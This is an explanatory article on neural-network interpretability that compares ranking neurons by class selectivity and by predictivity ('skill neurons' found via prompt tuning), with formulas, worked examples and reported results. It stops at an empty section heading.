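# Ranking neurons by predictivity or by class selectivity: how the choice of importance measure changes which units look critical

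## What a neuron is and three senses in which it can be important

Neuron ranking is a technique from interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers score every neuron in a network, sort the neurons by score and study the ones at the top, on the assumption that these matter most for the task. They can choose from several scores, which often put different neurons at the top. Predictivity is how accurately one neuron's activation predicts the task label, for instance whether a film review is favourable. Class selectivity is how unevenly a neuron responds to different classes of input. Causal importance is how much the network's output or performance changes when someone disturbs the neuron.

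Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, reported that highly selective neurons in image classifiers matter no more than unselective ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, reported that adding noise to their top-ranked neurons does far more harm than adding it to random ones. These results appear to conflict on whether ranking neurons is useful. But the two groups studied different kinds of network, counted different things as neurons and ranked them by different scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to the scores. Judging that claim requires being clear about what "neuron" and "important" mean.

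### Neurons, layers and feature maps

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list and passes it to the next layer. A neuron (or unit) is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. In the simplest kind of layer, the network computes each activation by multiplying each incoming number by a weight, adding up the products and a constant (the bias), and applying a simple nonlinear function (the activation function) to the sum. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activation varies with the input.

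Convolutional networks, which process images, slide a small filter of weights across the picture and record one activation at each position, producing a grid called a feature map. Every cell in the map comes from the same weights and responds to the same pattern in a different place, so Morcos and colleagues count the whole map as one unit. Their 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs in ten classes) has 2,816 units, going by the layer sizes they list. They average over the grid to get one number per map, and they set the whole grid to zero to remove a map. Ablation means fixing a neuron at a constant, usually zero or its mean, so that it no longer depends on the input. Perturbation is a broader term for any deliberate change to activations, including adding noise.

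Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries each token through the layers as a vector **x** of *d* numbers. Every layer has a self-attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately and holds about two-thirds of the parameters. Wang and colleagues write the feed-forward network as

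FFN(**x**) = *f*(**x**Kᵀ + **b**₁)V + **b**₂

Here K and V are matrices of learned weights, **b**₁ and **b**₂ are biases and *f* is the activation function. The neurons sit in the middle of the formula. Write **a** for the vector *f*(**x**Kᵀ + **b**₁); its *i*-th entry, *a*ᵢ, is the activation of neuron *i*. Multiplying out the last step shows what the neuron does with it:

FFN(**x**) = *a*₁V₁ + *a*₂V₂ + … + **b**₂

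The *i*-th row of K determines which inputs increase the neuron's activation, *a*ᵢ. The neuron then adds the *i*-th row of V, scaled by *a*ᵢ, to the token's vector. Ablating the neuron to zero removes this term from the sum.

Many studies define a neuron differently. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, and Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, use the word for a single dimension of the vector representation. By the latter's count, a word in the multilingual model M-BERT has 768 neurons per layer. A neuron in this sense is a position in **x**, whereas a feed-forward neuron is a position in **a**. A feed-forward neuron adds its row of V to the token's vector, so it can change every dimension at once, and each dimension receives contributions from all the neurons in the layer. A result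 about one kind of neuron may also hold for the other, but this has to be checked. Wang and colleagues chose feed-forward neurons because they wanted to know how skills are spread over a model's parameters, and each feed-forward neuron has its own weights.

### ReLU and GELU

The activation function *f* also differs between the two experiments. Morcos and colleagues used the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*x*) = max(*x*, 0), in every layer except the output. It leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. BERT, an early family of transformer language models, uses the Gaussian error linear unit (*Hadamax Encoding*, 2025). RoBERTa, the model in the 2022 experiment, is a retrained BERT that keeps this function.

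Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU by imagining a random switch on each neuron. The switch lets the input *x* through with probability Φ(*x*), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, and otherwise multiplies it by zero. GELU is the average output, Φ(*x*)·*x* + (1 − Φ(*x*))·0 = *x*Φ(*x*). An input of 2 gives about 1.95, close to ReLU's output of 2. An input of −1 gives about −0.16, whereas ReLU gives zero. The output moves back towards zero as the input falls further below zero, so −3 gives about −0.004.

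Under ReLU, a neuron's lowest possible activation is zero, at which it passes nothing on. Under GELU, the activation can be slightly negative, and so can its average over a class of inputs. A score that divides by the sum of class averages was therefore safe in the ReLU networks of 2018 but may be unreliable in a language model that uses GELU.

### Three questions about one neuron

Suppose a small classifier is given film reviews, half of them favourable, and labels a review favourable when its score is above zero. It has four neurons, A, B, C and D, and the score is B + C − D + 0.5, so A has a weight of zero.

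| Neuron | Activation, favourable | Activation, unfavourable | Does it carry information about the label? | Does ablating it to zero change the score? | Accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | yes | no | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | 100% |
| C | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | 100% |
| D | 1 | 1 | no | yes | 50% |

A predicts the label perfectly, but the classifier doesn't use it. B predicts the label just as well, and the classifier does use it. Removing B lowers the score of a favourable review from 1.5 to 0.5, which is still above zero, so accuracy doesn't change. Removing C as well makes the classifier call every review unfavourable. D's activation never varies, so it carries no information about a review, but setting it to zero raises every score by one and makes the classifier call every review favourable. D therefore ranks last of the four by how well it predicts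 the label and first by how much accuracy is lost without it.

The table's last three columns are the three senses of importance: whether the neuron carries information about the label, whether the model uses it, and whether performance would fall without it. Causal importance covers the last two, since a study may measure either a change in the output or a drop in accuracy. These two measures can disagree, as they do for B.

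Antverg and Belinkov separate encoded information, which can be read from a model's activations, from used information, which affects the model's output. Researchers usually look for encoded information with a probe, a classifier trained on the activations to predict some property of the input. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) also separates encoding from decodability. A representation encodes a property when the mutual information between the two (the amount that knowing one tells about the other) exceeds a small threshold. The property is decodable when some readout from a chosen family predicts it with an error below a chosen tolerance. A neuron that is active for 55% of favourable reviews and 45% of unfavourable ones encodes the label, but no readout from it alone can be right more than 55% of the time when the classes are equally common. A property is used if an intervention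 that changes its value also changes the distribution of outputs, and a property can be decodable without being used.

This last definition applies to the property, not to the individual neurons that a ranking orders. The toy classifier uses the label information, because B and C carry it to the output. Testing whether it also uses neuron A requires intervening on A.

The usual defence of simple linear probes, given in *Use and usability* (2026), is that they stand in for what the next layer could read in one step. A probe's success may therefore suggest that the network uses the information, but it shows only that the information is available. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, show how much availability and use can differ. They fitted two regressions that predict activity in a face-responsive area of the human brain from one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier.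 The regressions predicted new brain data about equally well. For each regression, they then silenced the 1% of the layer's units with the largest weights and recorded which of 1,000 image categories AlexNet could no longer recognise. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared what can be decoded from the tokens of a vision transformer that counts objects with what affects its answer. The study trained linear probes to read the count from individual tokens, and copied a token's activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed accordingly. In the middle layers, probes could read the count only roughly from tokens that covered an object, yet copying those tokens could flip the prediction. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same kind of token with over 90%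 accuracy, but copying had no effect. These results come from one trained model and synthetic images of black rectangles. They also concern whole tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers, so they don't show whether the same is true of single neurons. They do show that low decodability doesn't prove that a network ignores something. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied very small language-like models with two layers and one attention head. Probes could read the nesting depth of the brackets, but removing the directions that the probes relied on had almost no effect.

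Whether removing a neuron lowers performance depends on the rest of the network as well as on the neuron. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a neuron that separates function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating its readout changed the model's next-token predictions by a negligible amount, less than a thousandth of a nat (a unit of information). Removing the whole direction that carries the distinction from every neuron did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. The neuron was one of many copies, like B in the toy classifier.

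Networks can also compensate for the loss of a component. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing a song area of the brain stops the singing at once, while permanently destroying the area causes a deficit from which the birds recover. When a researcher ablates an attention head in a language model, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. Hu and colleagues also warn that ablation can establish that a component matters without showing what it computes. For example, removing D ruins the classifier, even though D only holds a constant.

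### Rankings and how to compare them

A ranking orders all the neurons in a network or layer from the highest score to the lowest. Ideally, researchers would find the best set of neurons of each size, which would require comparing sets. Antverg and Belinkov point out that 768 dimensions allow 768! orderings, a number with 1,885 digits, and that finding even one optimal subset is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the numbers grow. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten neurons out of 768, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take nearly 600 million years.

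Testing neurons one at a time takes far less computation, but Wang and colleagues still judged that perturbing every neuron in their model separately would take too much. One-at-a-time testing would also miss pairs like B and C, because each looks dispensable while the other is present. Most studies therefore compute a score for each neuron from its activations or from a probe's weights, rank the neurons by that score, and accept that the result is approximate.

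The approximation may not be unique either. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examines claims that a few neurons account for a language model's false statements. It explains that a sparse probe, which is penalised during training for using many neurons, can pick one neuron from a group of near-duplicates and drop the others. The paper treats a selection as doubtful when more than about 30% of the chosen neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set. It also repeats the selection on resampled data to check whether the same neurons are chosen.

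To compare two rankings, most of the literature uses Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* neurons without ties, take each neuron's position in both rankings, square the difference and add up the squares:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and near 0 for unrelated ones. If one ranking gives five neurons positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another gives them positions 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Wang and colleagues use ρ to ask whether similar tasks produce similar rankings of neurons. Morcos and colleagues use it to ask whether ablating more selective units does more damage.

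The coefficient gives every position equal weight, which is awkward when only the top of the list matters. If the first ten neurons in a ranking of 768 are swapped with those in positions 101 to 110, the old and new rankings share none of their top ten, but ρ is still 0.997. Counting the overlap at the top avoids this problem. Using one of their ranking methods, Antverg and Belinkov compared the 100 highest-ranked dimensions for grammatical number in Spanish and in French and found 70 in common. Two random selections would share about 13.

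## The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues scored the units of their image classifiers with a class selectivity index. It compares a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for all the other classes. The computation has four steps:

1. Run every test image through the network and record the unit's activation. If the unit is a feature map, average over its positions to get one number per image. A 2 × 2 map holding 0, 1, 7 and 0 becomes 2.
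2. Average these numbers over the images of each class.
3. Take the highest class mean, μmax, and the mean over all the other classes, μ−max.
4. Compute (μmax − μ−max) / (μmax + μ−max).

Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, dogs, ships and lorries, and one unit has mean activations of 6, 3, 1 and 2 for these classes. Then μmax is 6, μ−max is (3 + 1 + 2)/3 = 2, and the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit with the same mean for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. For an index *s* between 0 and 1, the top class activates the unit (1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*) times as strongly as the other classes do on average, which is 3 times for an index of 0.5 and 19 times for 0.9.

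Later work kept the formula with small changes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, add 10⁻⁷ to the denominator so that it can't be zero. They chose the index partly because it is differentiable, which let them add it to the training objective to raise or lower selectivity. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, average over all images outside the top class, which gives the same value when the classes are equally large. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) applies the index to image networks that learn without labels.

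### Where the formula comes from

Morcos and colleagues modelled the index on measures from systems neuroscience. They cite, among other precedents, a 1982 study by De Valois and colleagues of cells in the macaque visual cortex. Many such cells respond most to a bar at a particular angle, and some respond more when the bar moves in one direction than in the opposite direction.

Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, describe how researchers measure this. They sweep a bar across the part of the visual field that drives the cell, count the cell's spikes for each direction and subtract the background firing rate. The direction that gives the largest response, R_pref, is the preferred one, and R_null is the response to the opposite direction. Many papers then compute

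(R_pref − R_null) / (R_pref + R_null)

A similar index compares a cell's response to its preferred orientation with its response to the perpendicular one. These indices measure how strongly a single cell's firing depends on one physical property of the stimulus. The formulas do not include what the animal does with the signal.

Another precedent, by Freedman and Assad (2006), is closer to image classification. As *Thinking in spatial terms* describes, neurons in the parietal cortex distinguish categories of motion whose boundary the animal has learned. *Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization* uses a different kind of index for learned categories. It takes the average difference in response between stimuli from different categories, subtracts the average difference between stimuli from the same category, and divides by the sum of the two. A cell that responds to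 just one stimulus in its category gets about zero on this index, because its responses differ as much within categories as across them, but would get a 1 on the class selectivity index.

The direction index compares the preferred stimulus with one specific alternative, whereas the class selectivity index compares the top class with the average of all the others. In a network with 1,000 classes, the second class has a weight of only 1/999 in that average. Gale and colleagues computed the index for the top and second classes in three layers of AlexNet. The means were 0.491 and 0.464 in the first of these layers, 0.844 and 0.821 in the second, and 0.848 and 0.831 in the third. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, so calling it selective for maypoles would be rather misleading.

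Both indices are also biased upwards when the data are noisy, because the preferred stimulus is chosen based on the measured responses. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no orientation preference, using ten noisy trials per direction. A closely related index, which divides by the preferred response alone, came out at 0.58 instead of 0. The highest of several noisy class means tends to be too high for the same reason, especially if there are few images per class.

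### What the index leaves out

The formula uses only class means, so it doesn't depend on how much activations vary within a class. Suppose one unit has an activation close to 6 for every cat image, and another has an activation of 60 for one cat image in ten and zero for the rest. If both average 2 on all other images, both score 0.5. In data that Gale and colleagues generated to illustrate the problem, a unit that is active for a single image gets the maximum score of 1, the same as a unit active for all 100 images in the class.

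A measure called d′ (d-prime) does take the spread into account. *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features* uses it to measure category selectivity:

d′ = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)

Here *m*₁ and σ₁² are the mean and variance of the responses to one category, and *m*₂ and σ₂² are those for everything else. If the steady cat unit has a standard deviation of 1 for cats and for other images, its d′ is 4. The erratic unit has a standard deviation of 18 for cats, and its d′ is about 0.3.

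The index is also sensitive to how often a unit is silent. Gale and colleagues describe an AlexNet unit with an index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies. Its activation is exactly zero for about 83% of all images, which keeps μ−max low, but it is also zero for 72 of the 1,241 monarch images. More than 99% of the images above the unit's best threshold show something other than a monarch. That share is high partly because only about one image in 580 shows a monarch, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Still, an index of 0.92 suggests that the unit detects monarchs much better than it does.

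Multiplying every activation by the same positive number doesn't change the index, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally. A unit with class means of 0.006, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.002 scores 0.5, the same as a unit with means of 6, 3, 1 and 2. Adding a constant does change the index. If every activation of the second unit rises by 10, its top mean becomes 16, the mean of the others becomes 12 and the index falls to 0.14. The bias in the next layer can cancel the extra 10, so the classes are no harder to tell apart.

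The index is 0/0 for a dead unit, which has zero activation for every input. Morcos and colleagues set it to 0 in this case, and adding a small constant to the denominator also gives 0. The bottom of a selectivity ranking can therefore contain both dead units and units that are highly active for every class.

### Mutual information

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of information, because a unit with a little information about every class would score low. They therefore repeated their experiments with the mutual information between a unit's activation and the class:

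I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

The uncertainty about the class Y, in bits, is H(Y) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*), and H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the activation A is known. With four equally common classes, H(Y) is 2 bits. If a unit is active for exactly two of them, knowing whether it is active narrows the choice to two classes. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the unit's mutual information is 1 bit. The table compares the two scores for four such units, assuming that activations don't vary within a class.

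| Class means | Class selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 0.2 | 0.81 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third units carry the same amount of information, since each separates one class from the other three. The index gives the first a perfect score and the third a low one because it credits a unit for being active for one class but not for being silent for one.

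The gap widens with more classes. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, a unit that is active for just one of them has an index of 1 but carries only 0.011 bits of information about the class, because it is inactive 99.9% of the time and its inactivity rules out only one class. A unit that is active for 500 classes has an index of 0.33 but carries a full bit, so the two scores would rank these units in opposite orders.

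Mutual information is harder to compute because activations are continuous. Researchers have to estimate it, often by sorting the activations into bins, and the result can depend on the bins. It also counts any statistical relationship, even a complicated one that the next layer couldn't use. Morcos and colleagues found that mutual information, like class selectivity, was generally poor at predicting the effect of ablation, though the results were somewhat less consistent.

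### Negative activations

The index stays between 0 and 1 only if the class means are non-negative, because the difference between two non-negative numbers can't exceed their sum. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, state this assumption explicitly and take activations after a ReLU. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that GELU gives a negative output for every negative input. A neuron whose inputs are mostly negative for some class can therefore easily have a negative mean for that class.

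In a two-class task, μ−max is the lower of the two class means. The table shows what happens to the index when one or both means are negative, and when the denominator uses absolute values, |μmax| + |μ−max|.

| Higher class mean | Lower class mean | Index | Index with absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | −0.04 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.05 | −0.049 | 99 | 1 |
| 0.05 | −0.051 | −101 | 1 |
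| 0.03 | −0.05 | −4 | 1 |
| −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The third and fourth neurons are almost identical, but one would come near the top of a ranking and the other near the bottom. A slightly different sample of inputs could move a neuron from one end of the ranking to the other. The order also reverses when both means are negative, because the index then falls as the difference between the classes grows relative to the size of the means.

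Neuroscientists have the same problem, because subtracting background activity can make a response negative, and they deal with it in several ways. *Organization of Neural Population Code in Mouse Visual System* discards orientation indices below 0 or above 2, which removes 2,534 values from 26,186 cells, or nearly 10%. *Visual Experience Regulates the Intrinsic Excitability of Visual Cortical Neurons* uses a different orientation index and sets values above 1 to exactly 1, which affected 3 of 111 cells in the control group. *An inhibitory brainstem pathway reduces visual detection during background motion* uses absolute values in the denominator of its direction index.

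*Feature contamination* (2024) also uses absolute values when it measures selectivity in the GELU layers of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and it replaces μ−max with the mean over all classes. Absolute values bring the index back to between 0 and 1, but every neuron whose two means have opposite signs then scores exactly 1. This matters little in *Feature contamination*, which reports an average over neurons, but it could leave many neurons tied for first place in a ranking.

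### Depth, training and batch normalization

The index is typically fairly low in ordinary ReLU classifiers. Leavitt and Morcos report a mean of 0.35 for ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet and 0.22 for ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. (ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, and the number gives their depth.) On average, a unit's top class activates it roughly twice as strongly as the other classes do in the first network, and one and a half times as strongly in the second.

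Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rises with depth in both their CIFAR-10 network and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They note that this agrees with earlier evidence that classes are easier to decode with linear probes from deeper layers. Gale and colleagues' AlexNet figures show the same trend, with mean selectivity rising from 0.49 in the last convolutional layer to about 0.85 in the two layers after it. Ranking all of a network's units by selectivity will therefore tend to put those from late layers at the top, so any test of such a ranking has to separate the effect of selectivity from the effect of depth.

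Ranadive and colleagues tracked the index as a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet. It rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). It then fell quickly over three to five epochs and levelled off slowly in the early and middle parts, but stayed high in the last part. They suggest that the selective units in the earlier layers of a trained network are left over from the start of training.

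Batch normalization also changes the index. It rescales each feature map's values over a batch of images to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. Morcos and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks with it and four without. The networks without it had many highly selective feature maps and some dead ones. Batch normalization substantially lowered selectivity but raised the mutual information between feature maps and classes.

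Those two results are compatible. In the four-class table, a unit that goes from being active for one class to two falls from 1 to 0.5 on the index but gains information. Morcos and colleagues conclude that batch normalization favours feature maps with information about several classes over maps with information concentrated on one. Part of the fall may also come from how the index is calculated. Centring a map's values around zero before the ReLU makes the map less likely to be silent for whole classes, which raises μ−max. That alone wouldn't explain why mutual information rose.

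### Whether selectivity measures agree

"Selectivity" has many definitions, and more than one measure is called a "class selectivity index". *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines one from the class labels of the images that activate a neuron most, weighted by how strongly each image activates it. Such a measure depends on a neuron's strongest activations, whereas Morcos and colleagues' index depends on averages of its activity.

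Gale and colleagues compared the index with precision, the share of a unit's most activating images that come from the most common class among them. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.38 across AlexNet's units. The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11, so no class accounted for more than 11 of its top 100 images. The index correlated even less, at 0.14, with maximum informedness, which measures how well the best threshold on a unit's activation separates one class from the rest.

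Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures of selectivity for faces in VGG-16, a convolutional network that they had trained to recognise both faces and objects. The first was a face selectivity index with a cutoff of 0.3, which they equate with responding at least twice as strongly to faces as to other things. The second was d′, with a cutoff of 0.65. The other two were statistical tests of whether responses to faces are higher: a Wilcoxon test, which uses only the rank order of the responses, and a set of *t*-tests comparing faces with each of the other categories.

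The number of neurons found to be face-selective depended on both the measure and what counted as a neuron. When Lado and Dobs treated every position in a feature map separately, the face selectivity index selected up to 20% of them and the other measures at most 3%. When they treated each map as one unit, d′ selected the most, up to 35%. Summarising a map by its mean, as Morcos and colleagues do, dilutes a strong response in one small part of the picture, and it consistently gave fewer selective maps than using the maximum or the square root of the summed squares. Only the face selectivity index showed a clear rise with depth.

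Lado and Dobs also ranked the feature maps in the last convolutional layer by the effect of lesioning them (removing their contribution) and compared this ranking with those from the four measures. The face selectivity index came closest, with a correlation of only −0.29. The negative sign presumably reflects the direction in which they numbered the ranks. The other three measures gave rankings similar to one another but unlike those from lesioning and the face selectivity index. The measures agreed more in the trained network than in an untrained one from the middle layers onwards, and their agreement grew with depth only in the trained network.

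Despite these differences, the four measures were almost equally good at finding maps that carry information about faces. For each measure, Lado and Dobs trained a linear classifier on 96 chosen maps to tell 100 people apart, and accuracy was very similar. Because one map in a set can supply information that another lacks, this test is weak evidence about whether a measure ranked any particular map correctly. The study covers one kind of network and one category, but it found the same separation between information and causal importance that Morcos and colleagues had reported seven years earlier.

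## The predictivity score, and why it orders neurons differently

A neuron's predictivity is how accurately comparing its activation with a threshold predicts the task label. In a language model, a feed-forward neuron has a separate activation for every token, so a film review of 200 tokens gives 200 numbers per neuron, and researchers must decide which to use. Earlier methods took the average or the maximum over the input's tokens. Wang and colleagues tried both and found hardly any highly predictive neurons. They instead recorded activations at extra positions, which they added to the input through prompt tuning.

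### Prompt tuning

An ordinary prompt is text placed before an input to steer a language model. The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector from a fixed list. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) defines a soft prompt as a set of continuous vectors in the same space as these embeddings. The vectors need not match the embedding of any real token.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed training these vectors while freezing all the model's weights. For each training example, they put the vectors in front of the input's embeddings, run the model, and compute how the vectors should change to make the correct answer more probable. With a five-vector prompt, this trains 20,480 numbers per task for a model with 11 billion parameters.

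Wang and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa-base, which has 110 million parameters and was pre-trained to fill in blanks in text. They put a blank and 127 randomly initialised vectors before each review. They trained the vectors until the model filled the blank with "Positive" for favourable reviews and "Negative" for unfavourable ones. Each vector has 768 entries, so they trained 97,536 numbers, less than 0.1% of the model's parameter count.

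The same 127 vectors precede every review, but the activations at those positions vary between reviews because self-attention moves information from the review's tokens to the prompt positions in every layer, before the feed-forward network processes them. This is possible because RoBERTa's attention runs in both directions. In many newer models, a token can receive information only from earlier ones. For such a model, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, put the soft prompt after the question.

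Freezing the weights also means that every task uses the same neurons, so their rankings can be compared across tasks. The drawback is lower accuracy in small models. Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning matched training all the weights only in their largest model, which had 11 billion parameters. They studied a different family of models, but their result suggests that prompt tuning may not reach the best accuracy RoBERTa-base can achieve.

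### From activations to a score

Wang and colleagues calculate predictivity in four steps. First, they average neuron N's activation on soft prompt token *p* over all the training examples. This average, the baseline activation, serves as the threshold:

*a*_bsl(N, *p*) = (1/|D_train|) Σ *a*(N, *p*, *x*)

They then treat the neuron as a classifier that predicts label 1 when its activation is above the threshold and label 0 otherwise. Acc(N, *p*) is the share of correct predictions on the development set, a set of labelled examples kept out of training. For SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, they use 53,879 examples for training and 13,470 for development.

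A neuron that is usually wrong carries as much information as one that is usually right, since reversing its predictions makes them right. The third step therefore takes the better direction:

Pred(N, *p*) = max(Acc(N, *p*), 1 − Acc(N, *p*))

Suppose a neuron is above its threshold for one of five favourable reviews and four of five unfavourable ones. It classifies one favourable and one unfavourable review correctly, so its accuracy is 0.2 and its predictivity on that token is 0.8.

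Finally, they keep the neuron's best token out of the 127. They repeat the whole procedure for five prompts, P₁ to P₅, trained with different starting values and data orders, and average the results:

Pred(N) = (1/5) Σᵢ max over *p* in Pᵢ of Pred(N, *p*)

If the best tokens in the five runs score 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, the neuron's predictivity is 0.8. Sorting all neurons by predictivity gives the ranking, and the top ones are the skill neurons.

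Neurons that are predictive in every run get a high average, even if they predict in different ways. The best token can be in a different position each time. A high activation can also signal a favourable review in one run and an unfavourable one in another, because the formula sets the direction separately for each token.

Wang and colleagues chose the maximum over tokens after preliminary experiments in which averaging gave much lower scores. Their released code, *Skill Neuron* (2022), stores a score for every combination of layer, prompt token and neuron. For RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward neurons (36,864 in total), each run produces about 4.7 million scores. The paper's formula takes the maximum over tokens, but the code's instructions list only the mean and minimum as options, so anyone reproducing the ranking should check which rule the code applies.

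The ranking doesn't depend much on the label words. When Wang and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with random words, the neuron rankings from five different word choices had an average Spearman correlation of 0.87 across the tasks.

### Tasks with three classes

A single threshold can separate only two groups. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) say in *Neuron Empirical Gradient* that this makes activation-based methods less effective when a task has more than two answers.

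Wang and colleagues split each three-class task into two binary subtasks. In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The first subtask separates entailment from contradiction, leaving out neutral pairs. The second separates neutral pairs from all the others. In the Tweet task, a model classifies tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and the subtasks are positive against negative and neutral against the rest.

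Wang and colleagues score every neuron on each subtask, using prompts trained on the original three-way task. A three-class task therefore has two rankings, and a neuron's place in the combined list depends on the subtask where it does well. A list of 100 skill neurons for MNLI has 50 from each subtask, without duplicates. To get a single accuracy for the whole task, they take the top neuron from each subtask and train a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on the two activations.

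They simplify two other tasks further by keeping only two similar classes from each. They keep business and sports from AG News's four topics, and companies and athletes from DBpedia's 14.

### How accurate the top neurons are

The table gives Wang and colleagues' reported accuracies in per cent. "Top neuron" means the single most predictive neuron in two-class tasks and the logistic regression on two neurons in Tweet and MNLI. IMDB consists of film reviews, and the QNLI task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The "random model" has random weights and random prompts. The next two columns use the trained network with random vectors or an ordinary written prompt in place of the tuned vectors.

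| Task | Random guess | Random model | Random prompt | Written prompt | Top neuron, tuned prompt | Full prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| Tweet | 33.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
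| AG News | 50.0 | 62.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| DBpedia | 50.0 | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.7 |

In the five two-class tasks, one neuron is about as accurate as the whole prompt-tuned model. This doesn't mean that the neuron does the task by itself, because its activation depends on everything the earlier layers have computed, and training has shaped the prompt so that the model arrives at the right answer. A neuron in a late layer could reflect a result that many earlier neurons computed together. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, found that the most predictive neurons do tend to be in the upper layers. They repeated the procedure on RoBERTa and on the encoder of T5 (the half of that model that processes the input) and found only a few highly predictive neurons per task in each. RoBERTa's best neurons largely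 matched RoBERTa's accuracy, while T5's best neurons matched T5's accuracy or fell slightly short.

Wang and colleagues describe the top neurons as comparable to prompt tuning on every task, but on Tweet the neurons trail by 14 points, and the 33.3% baseline makes their result look better than it is. The test set described in *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2019) has 12,284 tweets, of which 5,937 are neutral, so a classifier that always answers "neutral" is right 48.3% of the time. The random model scores exactly 48.3% in every trial, as expected if the logistic regression had learned to always give the same answer. Measured from 48.3%, the top two neurons gain 7.7 points and prompt tuning gains 21.7, so the neurons achieve about a third of prompt tuning's improvement. Rosenthal and colleagues avoided this problem in their evaluation by averaging the share of correct answers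 within each class, a measure on which any constant answer scores one third.

### What the random prompts show

With random prompts, the best neuron on SST-2 still reaches 78.1%, far above the random model's 52.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that skill neurons most likely arise in pre-training and that prompt tuning only makes them easier to observe. Prompt tuning leaves the weights frozen, so it can't alter the neurons, but it can change their inputs and therefore how well their activations predict the label.

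The tuned prompt contributes more on some tasks than on others. Random prompts give 96.0% on AG News and 98.8% on DBpedia. On MNLI, they give 39.8%, compared with 74.7% after tuning, and on Tweet they do no better than always answering "neutral". The table supports the pre-training explanation well for topics and fairly well for film reviews. For MNLI and Tweet, it is also consistent with neurons that carry little information about the label until the prompt has steered the model towards the task.

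### Picking the best of many

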